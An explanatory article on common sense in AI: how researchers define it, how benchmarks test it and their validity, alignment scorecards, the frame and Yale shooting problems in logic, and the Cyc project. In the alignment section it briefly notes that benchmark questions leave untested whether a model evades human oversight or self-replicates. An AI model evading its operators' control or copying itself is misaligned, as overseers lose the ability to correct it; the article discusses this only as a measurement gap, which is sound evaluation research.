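# Common Sense in Machines: Encoding It, Testing for It, and Scoring Alignment

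## What is common sense, and what does it mean to test a machine for it?

Common sense is the everyday knowledge and judgement that people share and rarely put into words. Nearly everyone knows that a dropped plate falls, that an insulted guest may leave early, and that soup belongs in a bowl. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence" (AI), made common sense a goal of the field in 1959. Researchers still debate whether language models have it. These programs learn from large amounts of text to predict the next piece of text, and are often trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

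Researchers use the term "commonsense knowledge" for facts about everyday things, people and events that most people know without being told. "Commonsense reasoning" means using that knowledge to draw the ordinary conclusions a situation calls for, including ones nobody stated. For example, someone who knows that glass breaks may hear a crash and conclude that they should put on shoes before walking towards the sound.

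### A dropped glass

Suppose someone tells this story. Halfway through dinner, Anna's glass slipped and hit the kitchen tiles. Ben told the children to put their shoes on and went for the broom. Anna promised to buy him another.

The reader has to infer that the glass broke and supply other facts about objects: unsupported things fall, tiles are hard, broken glass is sharp and scatters, and soles protect feet. The reader also puts the events in order and estimates how long they last. The glass broke before Ben spoke, the pieces will lie there until somebody removes them, and Ben will be back in a minute or so. The reader draws conclusions about the characters' minds too: Anna did not mean to break the glass, Ben knows what happened, and he suspects that the children have not thought about their feet. The promise makes sense only to someone who knows that the glass was Ben's, that people who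 break other people's things offer to replace them, and that "another" means another glass, not another broom.

*Logical Formalizations of Commonsense Reasoning* (Davis, 2017) analyzes a paragraph about the Mona Lisa's disappearance from the Louvre in 1911. The paragraph never states that anyone stole the painting, but readers infer it because they know that paintings do not dissolve or move by themselves, that a museum can own a painting, and that the curators would want it back.

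Almost none of these conclusions is certain. A reader who then learns that the glass was plastic, or that the family was rehearsing a play, will drop several of them. Choi (2022), in *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, calls such inferences defeasible, meaning that further information can overturn them. Her example is a drawing of one monster running behind another in a tunnel. Viewers see a hostile monster chasing a frightened one, although the two faces are identical. They would think again if they learned that the monsters were practising a dance.

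### Domains and boundaries

The conclusions about the dinner fall under the headings that researchers commonly use: physical common sense (objects and materials), temporal (order and duration), social (what people believe, want and feel) and moral (what people owe one another). Davis adds space, biology, social institutions and facts about language, while *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) mentions tests of visual and numeric common sense. For the moral domain, Choi describes Delphi, a model she and her colleagues trained on 1.7 million examples of people's ethical judgements about everyday situations. Helping a friend is generally good, but helping a friend spread fake news is not, so a model needs more than a rule that approves of help. The headings are a convenience and can overlap. Ben's instruction about shoes, for example, requires both physical and social knowledge.

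Common sense differs from encyclopedic knowledge, which covers documented facts, often about particular named things, and from expert knowledge, which comes from specialised training. Davis limits common sense to "what a typical seven year old" knows about the world, excluding whatever schools teach explicitly. He counts the fact that a king beats a jack as specialised knowledge, but the fact that people play cards for fun as common sense. In an interview with the computing magazine Communications of the ACM, Choi says that most ten-year-olds have common sense.

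*What Really is Commonsense Knowledge?* (Do, Li and colleagues, 2024) tries to draw a usable boundary between common sense and "referenced" knowledge, which one could look up. For example, it is common sense that mountains are high, but Mount Fuji's height of 3,776 metres is referenced knowledge. Three trained annotators sorted 100 items from each of two well-known question sets, CommonsenseQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0. Two features best separated the two kinds of knowledge: whether people acquire it from their own experience, and whether it rests on shared belief rather than proof. By this standard, about 27% of the CommonsenseQA items and 56% of the CommonsenseQA 2.0 items did not concern common sense, give or take nine or ten percentage points. One such item in CommonsenseQA 2.0 was the statement that electrons are smaller than mesons.

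Other researchers might well have sorted the items differently, because the field has no agreed definition of common sense. The Machine Common Sense programme of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, describes it as a basic ability to perceive, understand and judge things that "nearly all people" share. *A Data-Driven Study of Commonsense Knowledge using the ConceptNet Knowledge Base* (2020) cites that wording but finds no official definition that is broad enough outside psychology. Do and colleagues surveyed the literature and found that most papers gave a definition of a sentence or a paragraph, fitted to their own dataset, and referred to earlier work for the rest.

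Common sense is hard to define partly because there is no obvious point where it ends and school knowledge begins. A child learns in the bath that some toys float and at school why they do. Davis, in later work that Do and colleagues quote, calls such boundaries "extremely vague" and considers it wasted effort to make them precise. The words "most people" are another difficulty. Davis admits that his seven-year-old is a middle-class, urban, English-speaking child of the twenty-first century, and people elsewhere may find different things obvious.

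Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing common sense is. *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (Brachman and Levesque, 2021) defines it as the ability to make effective use of ordinary, experiential knowledge to achieve ordinary, practical goals. On their account, people rely on it mainly when something unexpected interrupts a routine and they have to draw quickly on past experience to decide what to do next. If common sense were a stock of facts, a long enough quiz could in principle measure it, with questions such as whether a wheelbarrow weighs more than a grizzly bear. Under Brachman and Levesque's definition, such a quiz would measure only the knowledge part of common sense.

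### Writing it down, or learning it from text

A machine can get commonsense knowledge in two quite different ways. One is for people to write it down as explicit statements. This is a kind of knowledge representation, which means putting knowledge into a form, such as logical sentences or a graph, from which a program can draw conclusions. In the logical version that Davis describes, an engineer first chooses a logic, which determines how to build sentences and what follows from them. The engineer then defines symbols for the things in question and writes the knowledge as sentences in that logic. In the dinner example, the engineer might write that drinking glasses are brittle, that brittle things break when they fall on hard surfaces, and that tiles are hard. Given that Anna's glass fell on the tiles, the program can derive that the glass broke.

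A person who knows the symbols can read each sentence in such a collection as a claim about the world. If the program wrongly concludes that a plastic beaker broke, the engineer can find the sentence responsible and correct it. The difficulty is that common sense requires so many sentences. Choi reports that ATOMIC, a collection of everyday facts and rules in plain language, drew on more than 1.3 million entries and still had nothing about a person stacking kindling and logs.

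The other way is to train a language model on text instead of giving it a list of facts. Training adjusts a very large set of numbers until the model predicts text well, and whatever it has learned about glass and tiles is spread through those numbers. Davis points out that one can only occasionally match a single number to an intelligible feature of the world. Training on text covers a wide range of topics, since people have written about kindling, monsters and dinner parties. But writers tend to leave out what every reader knows. *Dimensions of Commonsense Knowledge* identifies this as a basic obstacle for programs that learn from text, and Do and colleagues argue that referenced facts appear in print more often and more consistently than commonsense ones.

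Researchers disagree about how far training overcomes that obstacle. In *AI still lacks “common” sense, 70 years later*, Marcus and Davis argue that reliable common sense does not simply emerge from large amounts of data. One of their examples is a model that treated the Earth as visible to an astronaut on the far side of the Moon. The models they discuss, such as OpenAI's o1, are old by the standards of 2026, so the examples don't show how newer systems perform. Choi favours combining language models with explicit statements of common sense. Her group's COMET is a language model trained further on ATOMIC's statements, and it produced sensible guesses about the man with the kindling, such as that he wants to start a fire, although ATOMIC had no such entry.

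An engineer can search a written collection to see whether it contains a fact, but to find out what a language model has learned, an evaluator mostly has to ask it questions and infer from the answers.

### Benchmarks and validity

Researchers usually test for common sense with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which they use to compare systems. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews 445 benchmarks for language models and describes each as a task and a metric that together stand for a phenomenon. In Physical IQA, for example, the phenomenon is physical common sense, the task is choosing between two answers to each question about the use of everyday objects, and the metric is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) compares a benchmark to an exam, in which the models are the test takers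 and the data supply the test items.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The idea comes from psychology, and *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) traces it to Cronbach and Meehl, who argued in 1955 that it matters whenever a test is supposed to measure a quality that, unlike length, nobody can measure directly. *The Benchmark Trap* also borrows a four-stage scheme in which a loose background concept, with all the meanings people attach to it, becomes a systematised concept, then a measuring instrument, and finally a set of measurements. For common sense, the stages might run from everything people mean by the term, to "what a seven-year-old knows about household objects", to 2,000 questions with two answers each, to a score of 85%. Something can be lost at every stage. The item about electrons and mesons is a small failure of construct validity,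 because a model can answer it correctly using physics textbooks without having any common sense. Bean and colleagues add that in this area it is hard to separate a model's reasoning from the knowledge it already has, so a wrong answer may reflect a missing fact or a failure to use one.

Criterion validity is the degree to which test scores predict performance on an outside task that needs the same ability. A written driving test has it if people with high marks go on to drive more safely. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, checked it for four commonsense benchmarks, including Physical IQA. They compared how 23 models ranked on the benchmarks with how they ranked on eight outside tasks, such as working out what a character in a story wrongly believes. Because generally better models tend to do better at everything, they also tested whether the commonsense scores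 improved predictions after accounting for a model's size and its results on tests of other abilities. The scores consistently improved predictions for only a few of the eight tasks. The models had between 1 and 72 billion parameters and came from families such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, so the finding does not directly cover the strongest systems of 2026.

### Alignment and scorecards

Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its users, developers or society want from it and respects the limits they set. An assistant asked to free space on a laptop acts in an aligned way if it clears temporary files and asks before touching the family photographs. A scorecard is an evaluation that rates a system on several criteria and reports the results as a profile, a grade or one combined score. A system might score 90 out of 100 for honesty, 80 for refusing dangerous requests and 40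 for staying within its permissions. The average is 70 and the minimum is 40, so a buyer who sees only the average may judge the system very differently from one who sees only the minimum.

The first difficulty in testing for alignment, as for common sense, is breadth. Both involve conduct in situations that nobody can list in advance, but a test has a finite number of items, and its designers may leave out whole areas. Measurement researchers use the term content validity for how fully a test covers what it is supposed to measure. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) reports an analysis of 194,955 benchmark questions against a list of model capabilities drawn from the EU's AI Act. Questions about a model's tendency to make things up accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while no questions covered evading human oversight, self-replication or autonomous AI development. A high score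 on these questions would therefore not indicate whether a model would evade its operators' control.

Much of what the tests should cover is also unstated. The owner of the laptop never mentioned the photographs, just as the story of the dinner never mentioned broken glass. A test designer has to turn some of these unstated expectations into items with a correct answer, and the test leaves out any that nobody thinks of. Once the items are public, they may end up in training data, and a model can then score well because it has memorized the answers.

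Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 78.2% defined what they measured, but almost half of those definitions (47.8%) were contested. They note that alignment benchmarks often target contested concepts, such as "harmlessness". One developer may consider a frank answer about drug doses harmful, while another may consider it harmful to refuse, and a fixed answer key can reflect only one of these views. Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the phenomenon precisely, acknowledge what the test excludes and measure its components separately. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026), a validity study of 56 benchmarks, also recommends that developers document the scope and boundaries of their concepts. Readers could then find out whether the frank answer or the refusal earned the point, although the documentation would not settle which one is harmless.

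## Why is common sense so hard to write down in logic?

McCarthy wanted people to give machines common sense by telling them things. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960; usually dated 1959) proposed a program called the Advice Taker, which he had described at a conference in Teddington, England, in late 1958. Most programs are lists of instructions to carry out in order. McCarthy observed that people mostly instruct one another by describing a situation and adding a few requests, leaving the listener to work out what to do. Users would improve the Advice Taker's behaviour in the same way, by adding statements about the world, and would need little or no knowledge of how the program worked. McCarthy and Minsky wrote in a progress report from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that they planned to build it in a new language for symbolic expressions, which became LISP.

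McCarthy defines a program as having common sense if it deduces by itself a wide enough range of the immediate consequences of what people tell it and what it already knows. In his example, a man at his desk at home wants to get to the airport. The program starts from sixteen premises. Some describe the scene, such as that the desk and the car are at home, and that the home and the airport are in the same county. Others are general, such as that a person can walk anywhere within a home, or that someone who has gone to a place is then at that place. The program would derive from these premises that the man could get to the airport by walking to the car and driving, and would issue the command to walk to the car.

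Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher in the audience, replied that the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas". He argued that the conclusion did not follow, because a taxi might be cheaper, the man might do better to cancel his flight, and the best choice depended on times and distances that the premises left out. He thought the decisive question was how a machine, even if it somehow held millions of facts, would pick out the few that bear on the problem.

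McCarthy answered that he had meant the example for studying kinds of reasoning, not for planning trips. He thought the conceptual difficulties already arose at this small scale, and that whoever solved them could then add complexity easily. His paper sketched a filing system for picking out facts, in which the program would look under the goal of being somewhere and find the rules about walking and driving. Researchers spent the following decades on the conceptual difficulties, which turned out to be hard even for stories of two or three events.

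### Situations, actions and the frame problem

The airport premises leave out time. The man is at his desk before the walk but not afterwards, so if a program stores "the man is at his desk" as a plain fact, the statement will soon be false. *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) sets out the situation calculus to deal with such changes. A situation is the complete state of the universe at an instant. Nobody could describe one in full, so a program stores only some facts about it. A fluent is a property that can differ from one situation to another. The expression result(a, s) stands for the situation that follows when someone performs action a in situation s.

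Suppose that in situation S0 a glass is on the table and a radio is playing. Ben carries the glass to the sink, which produces the situation S1 = result(carry(glass, sink), S0). An engineer who wants the program to reason about carrying writes an effect axiom, a sentence about what the action changes:

At(x, p, result(carry(x, p), s))

In words, whatever someone carries to a place is at that place afterwards. The program can now prove that the glass is at the sink in S1, but not that the radio is still playing. A statement can be proved only if it is true in every world that fits the premises, and these premises fit a world in which carrying a glass silences a radio. To rule that world out, the engineer has to add a frame axiom, a sentence about what the action leaves unchanged: if the radio is playing in s, it is also playing in result(carry(x, p), s).

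McCarthy and Hayes ran into this problem when they tried to prove that a person could look up a telephone number and then get through. They had to add a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after consulting the telephone book. They noted that n actions and m fluents (properties that can change) might require mn such statements. Ten actions and 50 properties make 500 pairs. If each action changes two properties, 20 of the pairs need an effect axiom, and the other 480 need a statement that the action leaves the property unchanged. In teaching slides on knowledge representation, Brachman and Levesque (2005) put the number of facts at about twice the number of pairs, or about 1,000 here, because separate facts are needed to say that a true property stays true and that a false one stays false. One of their examples is that electing a new prime minister of Canada does not change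 the colour of an object.

This is the original form of the frame problem, which is how to describe the effects of actions in logic without also writing down a huge number of obvious non-effects. An engineer who adds an eleventh action has to go through all 50 properties again, and a program with 1,000 actions and 5,000 properties has five million action-property pairs.

### Exceptions and side effects

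Even the statements about what an action does change are hard to get right. Someone who looks up a number and dials it will normally get through, but McCarthy and Hayes listed seven exceptions, including a page missing from the phone book, an inked-out number, a telephone system that is out of order and a person at the other end who has suddenly fallen ill. Almost any rule about everyday actions has an endless list of conditions, which researchers call the qualification problem. Adding the conditions to the rule also makes it harder to use, because the program then has to prove that the page is intact and the telephone system is working before it can conclude that dialling will succeed, whereas people dial without proving any of this first.

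The ramification problem is the difficulty of representing an action's indirect effects in logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard, and the spoon in it comes out too. The effect axiom for carrying covers only the cup. An engineer could add a general rule that a container's contents are wherever the container is, but this would contradict any frame axiom under which carrying a cup leaves spoons where they are. The frame axioms would need exceptions for spoons in cups, then tea in cups, then flies on spoons.

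General rules of this kind, which researchers call state constraints, bring a further difficulty because rules with the same logical form can affect actions differently. Canada has only one prime minister at a time, and appointing a new one ends the old one's term. A small garage holds only one car at a time, but a second car cannot enter until the first leaves. Both constraints have the form "at most one", but the first produces a side effect and the second makes the action impossible, so the engineer has to specify the difference separately.

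### Conclusions that a program can withdraw

People handle most of this with the rule of thumb that things stay as they are unless something changes them, which researchers call the common sense law of inertia. Classical logic cannot express it as a rule with open-ended exceptions because it is monotonic, meaning that new premises never remove a conclusion. A proof uses only some of the premises, and it remains valid when others are added. Suppose a program has proved that the radio is still playing and is then told that Ben unplugged it. The old proof is still valid, so the program can now prove both that the radio is playing and that it isn't, and in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction.

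Around 1980 several researchers designed nonmonotonic logics, in which new information can remove a conclusion. They came to the idea through the frame problem. According to *Defeasible Reasoning*, they did not know that philosophers such as Chisholm and Pollock had been writing about such reasoning since the 1960s. Mott writes in *Default non-monotonic logic* that the main systems all "exploit failure to prove". The program treats something as normal unless it can prove that the thing is an exception.

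Raymond Reiter's default logic does this with rules in three parts: an existing belief, an assumption that must be consistent with the program's other beliefs, and a conclusion. Hanks and McDermott (1986), in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*, give the example of a student who typically meets his adviser on Thursday afternoons. If he can consistently assume that next Thursday is typical, he may conclude that they will meet. If he then learns that the adviser will be out of town all week, the assumption is no longer consistent with his beliefs, and he withdraws the conclusion.

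McCarthy's circumscription reaches a similar result by comparing models, the states of affairs that fit the premises. The engineer groups all exceptions under one predicate, "abnormal". Circumscription then keeps only the minimal models, those in which the set of abnormal things cannot shrink without breaking a premise. A conclusion follows if it holds in every minimal model. A single sentence could now replace the 480 frame axioms: if a property holds before an action, and is not abnormal with respect to that action in that situation, it holds afterwards.

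A program using these logics may search for ever, because checking whether a sentence is consistent with everything else is not computable in general. McCarthy and Hayes had already pointed this out when they sketched an early version of the idea. Default rules can also conflict. Quakers are typically pacifists and Republicans typically are not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. Default logic yields two coherent sets of beliefs about him, which Reiter called extensions. If only beliefs found in both count as conclusions, nothing follows about whether he was a pacifist. Hanks and McDermott did not consider this a defect, since it is hard to see what else the logic should conclude.

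### The Yale shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott, who worked at Yale, then tried the new logics on a story about which nobody has any doubt. Someone loads a gun, waits for a while, and shoots a person. They revised the work for publication as *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987), and the example became known as the Yale shooting problem. It needs four axioms:

1. The person is alive at the start.
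2. Loading the gun makes it loaded.
3. Shooting the person with a loaded gun makes the person dead, and is abnormal with respect to being alive.
4. A property that holds before an action holds afterwards, unless it is abnormal with respect to that action.

No axiom gives waiting any effect. The gun should therefore stay loaded, and the person should die.

A reader can build the intended model by working forwards in time. Nothing forces an abnormality during the loading, so the person stays alive. Nothing forces one during the wait, so the gun stays loaded. The shot then kills the person, which is the only abnormality in the story.

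We can also work backwards, assuming first that the shot is normal with respect to being alive. By axiom 3, a loaded gun would have made the shot abnormal, so the gun cannot have been loaded at that point. But by axiom 2 it was loaded before the wait. It must therefore have become unloaded during the wait, and this is again the only abnormality in the story.

| | Intended story | Unintended story |
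|---|---|---|
| After loading | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun loaded |
| After waiting | alive, gun loaded | alive, gun not loaded |
| After shooting | dead | alive |
| The one abnormality | the shot ends the person's life | the wait unloads the gun |

Each model has a single abnormality, and removing it would break an axiom, so both models are minimal and circumscription keeps both. The program can conclude only what is true in both models. It can therefore conclude that the person is alive until the shot, but not whether the person is alive afterwards. Hanks and McDermott found the same two models in Reiter's default logic and in a third system that McDermott had helped to design. Changing how they represented time did not help either.

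Readers reject the unintended story because nothing happened that could have unloaded the gun. Yoav Shoham proposed capturing this by preferring models in which abnormalities come as late as possible, which selects the story in which the person dies. Vladimir Lifschitz revised circumscription so that an engineer could specify such an order. Hanks and McDermott objected that researchers already knew which answer they wanted and had found a preference that produced it. In their view, writing that preference as an axiom added little, because the preference was the real theory of the reasoning.

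A preference for late changes does not suit every story either. If Ben parks his car on Monday and finds it gone on Friday, the preference places the theft just before he looked, though the car could have been stolen at any time in between. Baker and Ginsberg (1989), in *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, tried another principle, that whether a situation is abnormal should not depend on how it arose. So many responses to the Yale example had already appeared that they opened the paper by asking what another could contribute.

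### Reiter's successor state axioms

In 1991 Reiter, whose own default logic had allowed the unintended story, published a solution that needs no defaults at all. For each property, the engineer writes one successor state axiom, which covers every way the property can come to hold or cease to hold. Its general form, for a property F, is:

F(result(a, s)) ↔ γ⁺(a, s) ∨ (F(s) ∧ ¬γ⁻(a, s))

The left side means that F holds after action a. The double arrow means "if and only if", ∨ means "or", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The condition γ⁺ lists the circumstances in which the action makes F true, and γ⁻ lists those in which it makes F false. So F holds after an action if and only if the action made it true, or it was true already and the action did not make it false. For the Yale story, supposing that only unloading empties the gun, two such axioms are enough:

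Loaded(result(a, s)) ↔ a = load ∨ (Loaded(s) ∧ a ≠ unload)

Alive(result(a, s)) ↔ Alive(s) ∧ ¬(a = shoot ∧ Loaded(s))

The program also needs to know that "load", "wait", "shoot" and "unload" name different actions. The first half of the axiom for "loaded" implies that the gun is loaded after the load action. The second half implies that the gun is still loaded after the wait, because waiting is not unloading. The person is alive until the shot, but not afterwards, because the gun is loaded when it is fired. Every step is ordinary deduction. The unintended story contradicts the axiom for "loaded", because only the unload action can make a loaded gun unloaded.

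In the earlier example with 50 properties, the engineer now writes 50 such axioms, plus one for each of the ten actions saying when it is possible. These 60 axioms replace both the 480 frame axioms and the effect axioms. Each of the 50 mentions only the few actions that affect its property. The saving depends on an assumption, which Brachman and Levesque make explicit in their slides, that the person building the system has already written down all the effects. Without that assumption, the engineer could not read "these actions change the property" as "only these actions change it".

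This assumption also limits the solution. If somebody secretly takes the bullets out during the wait, and the engineer never thought of that, the axiom for "loaded" is false. Because the logic is monotonic, the program cannot treat the discovery as an exception, so the engineer has to rewrite the axiom. The qualification problem also remains, because the axioms about when an action is possible still need a complete list of conditions. Someone also has to trace indirect effects in advance, so that the axiom for the spoon's location mentions carrying cups. Actions with random outcomes, such as flipping a coin, do not fit this form because it requires the action and the situation to determine the result.

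Using the axioms can also take a lot of computation. Thielscher (1999), in *From Situation Calculus to Fluent Calculus*, separates the representational frame problem, how to state briefly what an action leaves unchanged, from the inferential one, how to avoid working through all those unchanged properties. Successor state axioms solve only the representational problem. To work out the state of the world after 20 actions, a program may have to apply 50 axioms for each one, and most of those 1,000 steps only carry an unchanged property forward. Thielscher's fluent calculus instead represents the whole state as one expression and updates only the parts that an action changes.

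With these and other methods, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the technical frame problem as "more-or-less solved", which seems fair for the problem McCarthy and Hayes posed. "Solved" here means that an engineer who knows all the relevant causes can write them down concisely.

### Cracking an egg

Knowing all the relevant causes is hard, even in a small kitchen task. In 1997 Davis contributed an egg-cracking problem to *Problem Page*, a collection of challenges that Miller and Morgenstern maintained for researchers in the field. A cook knocks a raw egg against the edge of a glass bowl, cracking the shell in half. The cook then pulls the halves apart over the bowl, and the contents fall in with the yolk unbroken. The task is to write axioms from which this outcome follows.

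A program could do that with one axiom, "cracking an egg over a bowl puts its contents in the bowl", so Davis added variants. What happens if the cook brings the egg down very fast or very slowly? What if the bowl is upside down, smaller than the egg, or made of loose-leaf paper? What if the egg is hard-boiled, or the cook tries this with a coconut? Davis wanted solutions to have what McCarthy called elaboration tolerance. An acceptable solution should cope with a wide range of such changes, and its core should be reusable for other problems.

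Each variant requires knowledge that the one-line axiom leaves out. For the paper bowl, a program needs a rule that an impact cracks the shell only if the other object is stiff enough. For the upside-down bowl, it needs rules that liquids fall until something stops them and that a bowl holds liquid only on its hollow side. For the slow cook, it has to relate speed to force, and for the coconut, it has to compare the strength of a shell with the strength of an arm. A seven-year-old who has helped in a kitchen can answer most of these questions immediately.

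Miller and Morgenstern's page lists three solutions. Shanahan, in *An Attempt to Formalise a Non-Trivial Benchmark Problem in Common Sense Reasoning*, wrote his in the event calculus, a relative of the situation calculus, and complained that most logic-based research produced new logics with little effort to apply them to actual commonsense knowledge. Morgenstern's article on the egg problem, *Mid-Sized Axiomatizations of Commonsense Problems* (2001), runs to 52 journal pages. That length is only a rough guide to the work of formalising an act that takes a cook about five seconds, since the article contains explanation as well as axioms.

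Other problems in the collection are no easier. Patrick Hayes, McCarthy's co-author from 1969, contributed a "Cruel and Unusual Yale Shooting Problem", which replaces the wait with one of six treatments, such as five minutes at 1,000 degrees Fahrenheit or two years on a table in a public place. The weapon used on the victim, a turkey, may be a gun, a branding iron or a cup of poison. A successor state axiom helps with none of these 18 cases until someone has worked out how each treatment affects each weapon, such as what a stamping mill does to an earthenware cup. Davis thought that researchers could solve very few of the problems in the collection without simplifying them considerably.

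### Naive physics and its critics

In 1978 Hayes circulated his Naive Physics Manifesto. *A critique of pure reason* (McDermott, 1987) describes it as a call for an all-out effort to formalise commonsense knowledge in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some". Naive physics is the everyday understanding of things like liquids, containers and supports. Hayes objected to "toy worlds" of a few blocks on a table because commonsense knowledge is orders of magnitude larger, and he expected that work at full scale would need its own methods. He also wanted to keep this work separate from any computer program, so that researchers could judge an axiom about liquids, for example, before anyone decided how a machine would use it.

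McDermott had worked on this project himself, building a first-order logic of causes, continuous change and plans in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (1982). Five years later he concluded that the project rested on a false premise, that a large part of everyday thinking is deduction or something close to it. When Anna finds splinters on the kitchen floor and concludes that a glass fell, her premises do not guarantee the conclusion, since someone may have dropped a jar. She has chosen a good explanation from many possible ones. True sentences about glass do not determine which explanation to choose, so researchers who write down only those sentences leave out much of the reasoning. The Yale result of 1986 had suggested that a simple extension of deduction would not fill this gap.

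Reiter's later solution weakens part of this case, because it gets the right answer to the Yale story by deduction alone. But it does not affect McDermott's main point, since the engineer rather than the program decides what could have unloaded the gun. A defender of Hayes can also reply that any reasoner, deductive or not, needs knowledge about glass and jars, and that writing it in logic at least lets people check it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that someone who uses logic to build useful programs need not claim that people think in it or that it will lead to human-level intelligence.

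The argument is partly about how much work remains, and the record so far favours the critics. Nearly four decades after the manifesto, Davis, who has spent much of his career on such formalisations, still described commonsense reasoning as a very difficult problem in his 2017 survey. But small groups of academics wrote most of these axioms. Cyc, a far larger project to encode everyday knowledge in a logical language, tested how much a bigger team could achieve with more time.

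### The problem of relevance

Several philosophers concluded that the frame problem pointed to a deeper one, which no compact notation could solve. Daniel Dennett called it "a new, deep epistemological problem" that generations of philosophers had failed to notice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it with a robot that takes a cup from the cupboard to make tea. The robot's memory holds a vast number of sentences about the kitchen, the date, the temperature and the colour of the teapot. After moving the cup, the robot has to work out which sentences to reconsider, and checking them all would take too long. In what McDermott named the "sleeping dog" strategy, the program updates only the facts that the action directly concerns. This is fast, but the robot may miss that a spoon in the cup has moved too.

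Jerry Fodor asked how the robot could ever know that it had revised everything that needed revising, which he called "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Telling the robot to consider only what is relevant doesn't solve this, because relevance depends on the task. If the robot is making tea, it matters that the cup is now within reach of the pot, and if it is cleaning the cupboard, it matters that the shelf is clear. Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress, because the robot must recognise its context to select the relevant features, but can recognise that context only by selecting relevant features in light of a broader one. Fodor added that no boundary drawn in advance will work, because any fact can bear on any other in the right circumstances. Bar-Hillel had made a similar complaint in 1958, when he doubted that any program could separate the facts that matter for a given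 problem from all the others in the universe.

One answer is that a machine needs only limits on what it considers that work well enough, because people overlook things too. A chess novice can see the whole board and still miss the consequence of a move. Fodor accepted that people have limits but pointed out that this does not explain how to draw them. Another answer is that a huge memory need not make a search slow, since a search engine can find every web page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. But the user has already decided that those words are worth looking up, and that decision is the step that needs explaining.

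Dreyfus and the philosopher Michael Wheeler instead blamed the assumption that a mind works by drawing inferences from stored sentences. They looked for an alternative in robots that respond to their surroundings without such a store. Dreyfus admitted that the early robots of this kind responded only to fixed features of their environment, and so avoided the problem instead of solving it. He thought that familiarity with the world lets people work out what is relevant, but he did not explain how.

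In *Frame Problem*, Lormand (1998) is more sceptical of the whole debate and calls the philosophical objections that share the name "merely superficially related". He is right that solving the notational problem doesn't answer Fodor and doesn't need to. Fodor's and Dreyfus's arguments are also stronger as demands for an explanation than as proofs that machines must fail, since people have finite brains and usually remember the spoon. Some philosophers argue that the problem also arises for neural networks. Language models are neural networks, and some have advised people to walk to a nearby car wash, even though the car has to be there too.

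## What came of the attempts to collect common sense in databases?

Logicians had mostly worked on single stories, such as a telephone call or a gunshot. In July 1984 Douglas Lenat set out to write down everyday knowledge as a whole. His project, Cyc (from "encyclopedia"), began at the American research consortium MCC and moved in 1995 to a separate company, Cycorp, which he ran. Later projects replaced Cyc's logic with simpler formats that untrained people could use. Volunteers wrote short statements for Open Mind Common Sense, which grew into a graph called ConceptNet, and paid online workers wrote if-then statements about everyday events for ATOMIC. The simpler formats made statements much cheaper to collect, but a program could conclude less from each one.

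### Cyc

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cycorp's staff choose what to write. They read random pieces of text and look for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. One example is "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet." Readers know that "its" refers to the horse, but that it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". A staff member would note that horses have heads and that barns have roofs but no heads, then generalise each statement as far as it remains usually true, for instance to "animals have heads". The staff member could also add that two horses do not share a head and that a horse keeps the same head for life.

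The staff write these statements in CycL, a logical language. Cyc at first stored objects with slots for their properties, but by the late 1980s Lenat's team had found that this format couldn't express much of what people say, such as that one government hopes another will believe something. CycL therefore includes all of first-order logic and adds statements about other statements. It also allows very general rules, which save a lot of writing. The 10,000 most common kinds of living thing would need on the order of 100 million separate statements such as "no moose is a mouse", one for each pair. The staff instead connected Cyc to the Linnaean classification and added one rule saying that two groups have no members in common unless one is a subgroup of the other.

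Many everyday statements are true only in a particular setting. Jedi exist in *Star Wars* but not in reality, and a statement about who is king of Sweden is true only for certain years. Cyc's developers therefore assign each assertion to one or more contexts, which they call microtheories. Each context has assumptions, such as a year or a fictional world, that don't have to be repeated in every assertion. Assertions may contradict one another only if they are in different contexts. When a new assertion conflicts with an old one, a software tool alerts the staff, who work out where each assertion applies. By 2023 Cyc had about 10,000 named contexts.

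Lenat and Marcus illustrate the reasoning with a person who sees their daughter take her first step. To work out whether the person is smiling, a program needs six premises:

- A daughter is one of a person's children.
- People love their children.
- Someone who sees an event knows who did what.
- A first step is a significant accomplishment.
- People are happy to learn that someone they love has accomplished something significant.
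- Happy people smile.

The program assumes the person is not smiling and combines this assumption with the premises until it reaches a contradiction. It can then print the steps as an explanation. Every premise has exceptions, so the result is a strong argument rather than a proof. Cyc often finds arguments on both sides of a question and has rules for choosing between them, such as preferring the more specific one.

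A general program for finding such chains is far too slow for millions of assertions. Cyc therefore keeps extra copies of many assertions in special formats, each with its own fast reasoning program. One program stores in advance everything that follows from chains of locations, so it can look up in one step whether Austin is in the Milky Way. Cyc had 20 such programs in 1989 and more than 1,100 by 2023. Lenat reports that his team quietly switched off the general theorem prover, Cyc's fallback, around 2013, after it had timed out on over a million queries in a row. When Cyc is too slow at a new task, the staff ask experts how they avoid the long chain of reasoning, and often build another special program from the answer. This is a practical answer to Bar-Hillel's question about how a machine would pick out the few facts that matter, but people have to work it out again for each new kind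 of task.

Cyc contained about one million assertions in 1994 and 24.5 million in 2017. The project had used about 600 person-years and $60 million by 2002. Lenat and Marcus put the effort at 2,000 person-years by 2023, which comes to very roughly ten minutes per assertion. When Cycorp experimented with larger teams, total output generally fell.

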